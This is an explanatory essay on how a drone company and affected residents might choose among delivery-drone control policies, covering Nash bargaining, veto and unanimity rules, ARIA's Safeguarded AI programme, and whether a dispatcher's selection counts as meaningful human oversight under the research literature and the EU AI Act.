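A bargaining formula avoids comparing one person's scores with another's. It needs a fallback, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, is the achievable result that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the fallback.

Suppose the dispatcher cares only about time and the residents only about losses, and each side values its gains in proportion to their size. If talks fail, the company will keep using its old control software, which takes 45 minutes and loses 6% of drones. The product to maximise is then

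(45 − time) × (0.060 − loss)

For B, this is 19 × 0.040 = 0.76. A and C both score 0.25, and no mixture scores higher than B, so B is the solution.

Now suppose the residents could get a court to require human pilots, who would also take 45 minutes but would lose only 2.1% of drones. A is out, because the residents would rather go to court. If the company flies C on a share *p* of trips and B on the rest, the product is

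(19 − 14*p*) × (0.001 + 0.010*p*)

This is largest when *p* is about 0.63. The solution is therefore a mixture with 63% C, which averages 34.8 minutes and loses 1.37% of drones.

| Policy | Minutes saved | Product, fallback loss 0.060 | Product, fallback loss 0.021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0.25 | unacceptable to residents |
| B | 19 | 0.76 | 0.019 |
| C | 5 | 0.25 | 0.055 |
| 37% B, 63% C | 10.2 | 0.47 | 0.074 |

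(If the company insists on fixed policies, the second fallback produces a tie. E saves 11 minutes and cuts losses by 0.005, so it scores 0.055, the same as C.)

The formula has an advantage over equal weights. Counting losses per 1,000 flights multiplies every product by the same number, so the solution stays the same. Adding the reckless policy G to the list doesn't change the solution either, although it switched the choice under equal weights from B to A.

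But the formula still contains an exchange rate that depends on the fallback. At the solution, the implied rate is the dispatcher's gain divided by the residents' gain. That is 19 / 0.040, or 475 minutes per loss, with the first fallback and 1,400 with the second. The policies and everyone's preferences are the same in both cases. Only the residents' ability to go to court differs, and the drone's model does not include it. Someone has to make a value judgement about whether to measure gains from what the company does today or from what the residents are entitled to.

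If the residents are entitled to no drones at all, their fallback loss is zero, so every policy makes them worse off and no bargain is possible unless the company compensates them. At the other extreme, using today's practice as the fallback rewards a company for having been careless, because even policy A then counts as an improvement for the residents.

The two sides may not need to agree on an exact fallback. If the fallback time is 45 minutes, B is the solution for any fallback loss between about 3.4% and 11.5%. Below that range, small differences in the fallback loss change the solution a lot, so it matters that both sides report it honestly. If the residents convince a mediator that human pilots would lose 1.5% of drones instead of 2.1%, C's share of the flights rises from 63% to 93%.

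### Stakeholders who disagree about the facts

The bargain also assumed that both sides believe the figures in the table. Residents may suspect that the company's model understates the wind between the buildings, and that suspicion changes which agreements are efficient.

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy looks better to one stakeholder, by that stakeholder's own beliefs, without looking worse to another. If all stakeholders share the same beliefs, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that such a policy maximises a weighted sum of their interests, with fixed weights. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) prove in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* that when beliefs differ, the weights must shift over time towards the stakeholders whose predictions come true.

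In one example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Half a cake is worth 20 to either of them and a whole cake is worth 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which is effectively a bet on what color the robot will see.

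Each person's weight is proportional to their starting weight multiplied by the probability their beliefs assigned to everything observed so far. Suppose the dispatcher thinks B loses 1% of drones, the residents think it loses 3%, and they start with equal weights. If three drones crash in the first 100 flights, the residents' weight rises from 50% to about 79%. If none crash, it falls to about 11%. The drone would become more cautious after crashes and less cautious without them. Each side would sign the agreement expecting its own weight to rise.

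Desai and colleagues showed this in a small simulation of a robot on a grid. One person wanted the robot to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that one move in five would slip. In a world without slips, the robot set off towards goal 2, but turned round after eight successful moves and went to goal 1. In a slippery world, its first move slipped. This ruled out the first person's belief, and the robot ignored goal 1 from then on. Desai and colleagues point out that someone who sees the robot start to favour the other person's goal may be tempted to end the cooperation.

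A front computed from one shared model leaves out such bets, because the model assigns everyone the same probabilities and the weights stay fixed. If the residents hold different beliefs, they may reject A, B and C in favour of an agreement that the software did not evaluate, such as flying B for 100 trips and switching to C if more than one drone crashes. They may also disagree about which policies are dominated.

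The cake example shows why the company shouldn't rush to offer bets, though. Whatever colour the robot sees, the bet produces a total of 30, while sharing produces 40. If red and green are equally likely, Alice and Bob each average 15 under the bet and would both have done better to share. The bet appeals to both of them only because at least one of them is wrong about the odds. It is also somewhat unfair for residents who overestimate the crash rate to lose their say over how much a crash matters. Where testing is affordable and safe, both sides would avoid these problems by running test flights together and then accepting a single front.

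### Proposals for advanced AI

Some researchers want to use bargaining over verified policies to govern systems much more powerful than a delivery drone. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, outlined a way for groups of people to direct an advanced AI without giving it open-ended control.

In this plan, AI services first help people build a mathematical model of the world and state what they want in its terms. Some of these services look for futures that satisfy the stated wishes but that people would still hate, in order to find missing objectives. The software then trains policies for various weightings of the objectives. A "bargaining solver" calculates what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and selects a Pareto-optimal bargain, using a public source of random numbers if the bargain is a mixture of policies. The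 stakeholders then read reports on the proposed policy and on what would happen without it, and decide whether to deploy it, for instance by a weighted majority vote.

The proposal doesn't specify which bargaining solution to use or what the fallback is. The final vote makes the missing fallback a more serious problem, because the real fallback is whatever happens if voters reject the bargain. If 60 of the drone's 100 voters expect a rejection to lead to A, they have a reason to vote against B. In 2024, Davidad added a note calling the draft largely outdated and pointing to its successor, the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body.

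*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan for a £59 million programme in which AI would run systems such as electricity grids only after a "gatekeeper" had proved limits on the probability of harm. Dalrymple acknowledged that if AI systems can be made to obey any specification, the one chosen might ignore some of the people affected. Part of the programme was therefore to develop ways for diverse groups to deliberate about acceptable risk, suggest bargaining solutions, and make go/no-go decisions about each deployment, release or publication.

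ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals, offered £3.4 million for this work. It asked for methods that could explore a Pareto front and find the policy that implements a bargain in a reasonable number of steps. It also asked how to elicit societal risk curves, which the nuclear and aviation industries use to show how often accidents of a given death toll may happen. A risk curve would let residents accept occasional roof damage while ruling out a crash into a school, a distinction that a single probability of loss cannot express. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the agency funded six teams, including one on aggregating safety preferences and one on specifications that people write through deliberation.

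ARIA then cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised machine learning and moved its £18 million to general tools for modelling and proof. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the decision to the speed of progress in frontier AI. In the new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), programme director Ammann also concedes that a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann still lists the social questions of how to elicit and aggregate preferences among the open challenges, and asks for bargaining solutions that work when people's attitudes to risk are only partly known.

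AI companies have not solved this problem in their own decisions either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they mostly judge if a risk is acceptable by checking whether a model has reached certain capability thresholds, often without a safety margin. Methods for combining separate risks into one judgement about the whole system are still underdeveloped.

### Vetoes and minimum standards

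A later paper from the team working on safety preferences, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), bears on the 60–40 vote. It considers which options a society should permit at all and leaves the final choice for later. It gives three reasons to exclude an option: too few people accept it, it harms a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better one exists.

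One approach protects minorities by adapting an older voting rule that gives a group blocking power in proportion to its size. A group can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and they all prefer a large enough share of the other options to it. As a fraction of the whole list, that share must be greater than 1 minus the group's share of the voters.

For the drone, suppose the 40 residents accept only C, and the 60 customers accept A and B. The residents all prefer B and C, two thirds of the list, to A. This exceeds the required 0.6, so they can block A. They cannot block B because they prefer only C to it. The customers can block C, since they prefer two thirds of the list to it and need only 0.4. This leaves B, although A would have won the vote.

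However, the result depends on which policies are listed. Suppose the software offered four policies slower and safer than B, instead of only C. If the residents still found B unacceptable, they could block it as well, since they would prefer four of the six options. The customers could block all but the fastest of the four, leaving only that policy. An analyst could therefore change the outcome by adding near-duplicates of C.

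Dong and colleagues tested their rules on survey data and simulated votes. In one data set, people had judged AI responses to ethical questions, and in another they had stated priorities for allocating kidneys. The rule that permits whatever a majority accepts let through at least one option that a minority should have been able to block in 50 of 319 cases about AI responses and 37 of 60 about kidneys. In all 60 kidney cases, the veto rule made the opposite error, permitting at least one option that fewer than half of the people accepted.

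A third rule avoided both failures in every data set. It compares the size of the blocking group with the number of people who accept the option. Small groups therefore have roughly proportional power, and groups near half the population can block almost any option. In a population of 100, ten people are guaranteed the power to block about 11% of the options, and 40 can block about 67%. The rules assume that people answer honestly. A resident could gain by pretending to find B unacceptable, just as one could gain in the Nash bargain by exaggerating the fallback.

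Another ARIA-funded paper, *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026), gives every stakeholder a veto. Its method searches for a randomised mixture of options that meets everyone's minimum standard. Stakeholders only tell the software whether they would accept a particular mixture, so they never have to state a weight or a limit.

Suppose the dispatcher will accept an average of up to 34 minutes and the residents will accept losses of up to 1.5%. No fixed policy satisfies both, but an even mixture of B and C does, at 33 minutes and 1.5%. To find such a mixture, the software presents one for everyone to accept or reject. If the residents reject B, it shows them mixtures of B and C, halving the range after each answer, until it finds the point where they switch from no to yes. With three or more options, it repeats this for several pairs, which reveals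 exactly which mixtures the residents accept, provided they judge a mixture by its average. It then presents a mixture consistent with all the answers so far, and continues until everyone accepts or it has proved that no mixture can work.

The number of questions grows at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders, so the method suits a handful of institutions better than 400 households. Choo and colleagues have in mind the safety, compliance and other reviews that an AI system must pass before release. In a large group, one person who rejects every flight would make agreement impossible. The obvious alternative to unanimity is to find the mixture that the most people accept, but this is NP-hard even when everyone's standards are known.

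People often set their minimum standard by comparison with the system already in use, so the choice of fallback matters here too. A proof that no mixture is acceptable can show when to look for other options. If the residents lowered their limit to 1.2%, the fastest mixture of A, B and C that met it would take 37.2 minutes, which is too slow for the dispatcher. Further talks about those three policies would be pointless, and the company would do better to fit the drones with parachutes or reconsider the river route.

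## Judging whether the human choice was oversight

If the company and the residents settle on policies A, B and C, and a dispatcher selects one before each flight, the company can tell its regulator that a human oversees every drone. Whether that is true depends on what oversight requires beyond selecting a policy.

### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person does this effectively only under four conditions:

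- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
- Self-control: the person can decide on any available action and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted, or whose job is so dull that anybody's mind would wander, may lack it.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

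On this view, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is someone who meets these conditions and also has good intentions. The conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the system.

A dispatcher with a verified table has better epistemic access than most overseers, at least within the model, because the table gives the odds of losing a drone under each option. Causal power is less certain. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to influence the system. Policy C uses 65% of a full battery. If the drones usually take off with 60%, and the control software then quietly flies B instead, selecting C changes nothing. (An unattractive option is different. C is a real option if the drone would fly it, even if no dispatcher wants to wait 40 minutes.)

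The dispatcher's bonus for fast deliveries threatens the fourth condition. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where one person has to find the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software's ranking. Having to explain decisions may make people more careful, but it may also stop them from overruling the software if every override requires a report. If choosing B takes one click and choosing C requires a form, the company will find many choices of B in its records.

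*On the Quest* is a conceptual paper, so it doesn't show how often real overseers meet the conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies those conditions to the design of the overseer's job. It links self-control to stimulating work and autonomy, which a dispatcher who picks from the same three policies all day may not have.

### Relying on a person at the end

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that human overseers can usually do what the law expects of them. Green surveyed 41 policy documents requiring human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that a human keep discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Most of the research Green reviews suggests that people can't reliably perform any of these roles. Judges in several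 US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

These failures don't carry over directly to a Pareto front, because the police had to notice when the software was wrong, while the dispatcher has to choose between A, B and C, which are all correct answers within the model. But Green also cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk, relative to other considerations, in simulated pretrial and sentencing decisions. A table of minutes and losses could similarly make dispatchers think less about noise, even if they know that the drones wake people up.

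Green also objects that a human in the loop makes a doubtful system easier to defend. The Austrian Public Employment Service had an algorithm for assessing job seekers, which it promoted as objective and precise. When critics pointed to its limits, the agency called it a mere "second opinion" that a human would review. The drone company could likewise advertise its proofs when it applies for a licence, then point to the dispatcher's freedom of choice after a crash.

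### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person in the loop to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest operator may absorb the blame, which protects the system and the people who designed and managed it.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off pumps that would have helped cool the core. The accident had begun with a blocked pipe, and managers had known about problems with that pipe for weeks but kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human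 error. Elish accepts that the operators made errors, but they were relying on information from a system that other people had designed.

Elish's second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice had probably blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and the crew failed to correct the stall that followed. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that a Paris appeals court convicted both companies of corporate manslaughter in May 2026 and held them "solely and entirely responsible". Both said they would appeal. Courts can move the blame back to the organisations, but this one did so almost 17 years after the crash.

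A dispatcher could easily become a crumple zone, taking the blame for someone else's error. The table listed B's losses as 2%, and the log records who selected B but not who estimated the wind between the buildings.

The dispatcher may also feel responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which overseers with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. The comparison doesn't show how people feel when they have a choice in name only. If a list of three policies is enough to make a dispatcher feel in control, a company could produce that feeling without giving up any control.

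### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these conditions legal duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the wording after the July 2026 changes.

Article 9 deals with risk before anyone uses the system. The risk that remains after its risk management measures must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", and testing must use metrics and probability thresholds set beforehand. The article doesn't give an exchange rate or an acceptable level of risk, but it implies that somebody must make this judgement before a dispatcher sees the list. A provider that includes A has to find a 5% loss rate acceptable, because any dispatcher might select A. The Act also defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so "2%" doesn't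 fully describe the risk until someone works out what a falling drone might hit.

Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system while it is in use be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation. To have this power, the dispatcher would need to be able to refuse the whole list. Choosing C instead of B would not be enough to show it, since both are outputs of the same software.

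Sterz and colleagues find that Article 14 reflects their first three conditions but includes little that corresponds to fitting intentions. A dispatcher who gets a bonus for speed could satisfy the article and still be a poor overseer.

These duties do not apply yet. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in many regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The Act's general start date had been 2 August 2026. According to the amending law, compliance was harder than expected because technical standards and national authorities' preparations were late.

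Even then, Articles 9 and 14 won't apply directly to the drone as a product. The Act leaves aviation mostly to its own legislation, which is to include matching requirements "in due course". For now, the company would have to meet this standard voluntarily.

### Arguments for and against selection as oversight

The argument in favour correctly starts from the need for a value judgement, since dominance cannot rank A, B and C. But this doesn't show that the dispatcher should make that judgement, because a council could fix the rate a year in advance and leave the dispatcher nothing to select.

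The argument therefore needs a premise about the dispatcher, such as that the dispatcher has a mandate to make the choice. An employment contract lets a dispatcher decide how many of the company's own drones to risk, but not how much risk to impose on the 400 homes under the route. The dispatcher has a mandate for that decision only if the residents, or a public body acting for them, have agreed.

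A different premise is that the dispatcher knows something that isn't in the model. This is true on some days, but on others the dispatcher's choice adds only a preference.

The argument against calling the dispatcher's choice oversight begins with the decisions other people had already made, from the list of objectives to the design of the chart. The dispatcher's choice still matters, since A loses 40 more drones per 1,000 flights than C. How much it matters depends on the shortlist, and the company can measure this. If the shortlist contained only B and E, the dispatcher would control a difference of 4 drones per 1,000 flights, whereas the engineers' choice between nominal and worst-case probabilities changes B's figure by 25.

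Critics can also object that the dispatcher may never see the exchange rate that a selection implies. The company can fix that by printing "200 to 1,400 minutes per drone" beside B. Finding out whether the dispatcher accepts the figure is harder, because people often endorse whatever is on the screen.

The final step, that someone who doesn't know the rate has made no judgement about the trade-off, is often true but doesn't apply to a dispatcher who is following a legal limit on losses. A log that contains only "B" can't show which dispatchers had such a reason.

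### When a person adds error instead of information

Local knowledge improves a decision only if the person uses it well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI did alone and together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better on its own.

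The average combines opposite results. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI alone outperformed people, adding a person made its results worse by 0.54. One of the studies found both patterns using the same experimental design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average.

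The meta-analysis can't show that software would choose between A and C better than a dispatcher, because that choice has no correct answer to check against, unlike the question of whether a hotel review is fake. It does bear on the factual questions within that choice, such as whether B's 2% holds today. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and AI has become far more capable since, so it is now more likely to outperform people on many factual questions.

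One remedy is to give each side the part it does better. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was far from significant. Sterz and colleagues mention a related success. Software narrowed the options to a set that contained the right answer with a guaranteed probability, and people who chose from that set did better on some tasks. A Pareto front also narrows the options, but it guarantees only that no other option is better on the listed objectives.

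The drone company can calculate how good its dispatchers have to be. Suppose it sets *r* at 600, so that the software normally flies B, and lets dispatchers switch to A when a parcel is urgent. On an ordinary flight, A scores 50 and B scores 38, so a mistaken switch costs the equivalent of 12 minutes. If a parcel is so urgent that each minute counts five times, the scores are:

A: 5 × 20 + 600 × 0.050 = 130

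B: 5 × 26 + 600 × 0.020 = 142

A justified switch therefore gains the equivalent of 12 minutes and a mistaken one loses the same amount, so the dispatchers help only if more than half of their switches are justified.

That is hard when urgent parcels are rare. Suppose 50 flights in 1,000 carry one, and dispatchers recognise 40 of them but also switch on 10% of the other 950 flights. They then switch correctly 40 times and wrongly 95 times, so the company would have done better to forbid switching. If they switched on only 2% of ordinary flights, they would make 19 wrong switches and leave the company better off. An "urgent" box on the order form might do better still, because it would put the dispatchers' knowledge into the model. Green similarly recommends that governments change or stop using an algorithm that ignores something essential, instead of hoping that people will compensate.

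### Fixing the rate in public

Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the decision in writing and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. The drone company could likewise publish its objectives, its wind data and a rate of 600 minutes per drone, and ask the town council to approve them. The software would then select B, and no dispatcher would be accountable for the trade-off.

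A single rate also prevents a problem that nobody can see by checking one flight at a time. Suppose half the dispatchers always select A and the other half always select C. Every selection is Pareto-optimal, but the fleet averages 30 minutes and loses 3% of its drones, the same as D. Flying B on every trip would be faster and safer.

Public rates also have drawbacks. A delayed lunch counts the same as a delayed blood delivery unless the council approves separate rates, and each extra rate is another rule to agree on and keep up to date. Councillors who would quietly tolerate some crashes may refuse to approve a rate for them. Approval can also take months, which is too slow to respond to a storm arriving the same day.

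The policy can also change under a fixed rate without anybody deciding to change it. At 600 minutes per drone, the software switches from B to C when it uses worst-case probabilities, so an engineer who updates the wind estimates could add 14 minutes to every flight without changing the published rate. The company should ask the council to approve the resulting policy as well as the rate, and to review the choice whenever the software selects a different policy.

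The company could combine the two approaches by making the public rate the default and letting dispatchers depart from it when they can name a fact the model lacks. It would then review the departures and withdraw the permission if fewer than half of the switches to A were justified.

### Choosing and picking

A rate doesn't always favor one policy, since A and B tie for a manager who values a drone at exactly 200 minutes. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish choosing, which is selecting for a reason, from picking, which is selecting without a preference between the options. A shopper who takes one of several identical tins of soup is picking. The manager would be picking too, and could just as well toss a coin.

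A dispatcher who can't decide between A and B may not be indifferent between them. Suppose engineers cut A's time from 20 minutes to 19. An exactly indifferent dispatcher should now choose A, so if the dispatcher is still torn, the two options were never equal. Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that options can be "on a par", or comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good.

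A simplified model of this gives the dispatcher a range of rates, say 100 to 300 minutes per drone. A and B tie at a rate of 200, or 233 with the faster A, and both rates are inside the range. At least one rate in the range favours B unless A takes 17 minutes or less. Other philosophers explain such cases by vagueness in the word "better", or by ignorance, in which case the dispatcher has an exact rate but doesn't know it. The explanation affects what the company should do. If the dispatcher is ignorant of an exact rate, more information or time might reveal it, but if A and B are on a par, no further fact about them will make one better.

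Chang has argued in later work that people can still respond rationally to parity by committing themselves to one option, which gives them a new reason to favour it. A company might commit to being the careful carrier in its town and fly B for that reason. The commitment has to come from somebody who can speak for the company and keep to it. A dispatcher's own commitment can't bind the colleague who takes over the next day.

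Picking is harmless when the options differ only in ways that matter to the person who picks. Picking between A and B also determines whether 20 or 50 drones per 1,000 flights come down, some of them on other people's roofs. If the company has no reason to prefer either option, it could ask the residents, who probably have a reason to prefer one.

### An audit of five questions

The audit below is this reference's own synthesis of the arguments above. Nobody has tested it.

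1. Can the chooser state the exchange rate and accept it? Ask in a form that isn't on the screen, such as how many extra minutes per flight would be worth accepting to save 10 drones in 1,000 flights. Answers between 2 and 14 minutes fit B. If the chooser followed a limit instead, ask where the limit came from.
2. Does the choice survive a changed display? Add F to the list, for instance, and see whether the chooser still selects B.
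3. Can the chooser reject every option? Find out what happens after a refusal. Grounding the drone and sending a van is a real alternative, but a screen that returns to the same three policies is not.
4. Do the people at risk accept the chooser's mandate? They need not agree with each decision. A vote or the approval of an elected council could be enough, provided they knew about the chooser's incentives.
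5. Does the chooser know something that the model lacks? Ask for it before the flight, as a fact that somebody else could check.

The answers shouldn't simply be added up. A regulator with a clear mandate and a defensible rate can fail the fifth question and still make a legitimate choice, but then has little reason to make it flight by flight instead of once, in public. A chooser who fails the first two has given no evidence of a value judgement, so only special knowledge could justify the choice. A chooser who can't reject every option can trade minutes against drones but can't act when all the options are unsafe. If the people at risk don't accept the mandate, the company is imposing even a careful choice on them.

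### Two choices of B

Suppose a duty manager selects B on Tuesday afternoon, and a dispatcher selects it near the end of Thursday's night shift.

| Question | Duty manager | Night dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| States and accepts the rate? | Would accept 6 extra minutes per flight to save 10 drones in 1,000, or 600 minutes per drone | Has no figure, and agrees to any rate on the screen |
| Survives a changed display? | Still selects B from a list of B, C and F | Switches to C, the new middle option |
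| Can reject every option? | Can ground the fleet and send vans | Has to select one before the screen will close |
| Mandate accepted? | The council approved the manager's role and pay | Nobody told the residents about the speed bonus |
| Knows something extra? | The roof will be windy all afternoon, so C could wait for hours | No |

The company's log contains the same entry for both flights: policy B, 26 minutes, 2% risk of loss, selected by a human. If the model is right, the flights are equally safe. The audit shows that the night dispatcher's click is no evidence that B was right, so the company shouldn't cite it as oversight or blame the dispatcher if the drone crashes. The audit doesn't show that the dispatcher selected the wrong policy, since B may be what the residents would have wanted on Thursday.

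The company could fix Thursday's arrangement by having the council approve a rate, letting the software apply it at night, and giving the dispatcher a button that grounds the fleet. This would not require better charts or longer training. The dispatcher would no longer have to decide what a drone is worth, and could watch for storms that would make all three figures wrong.
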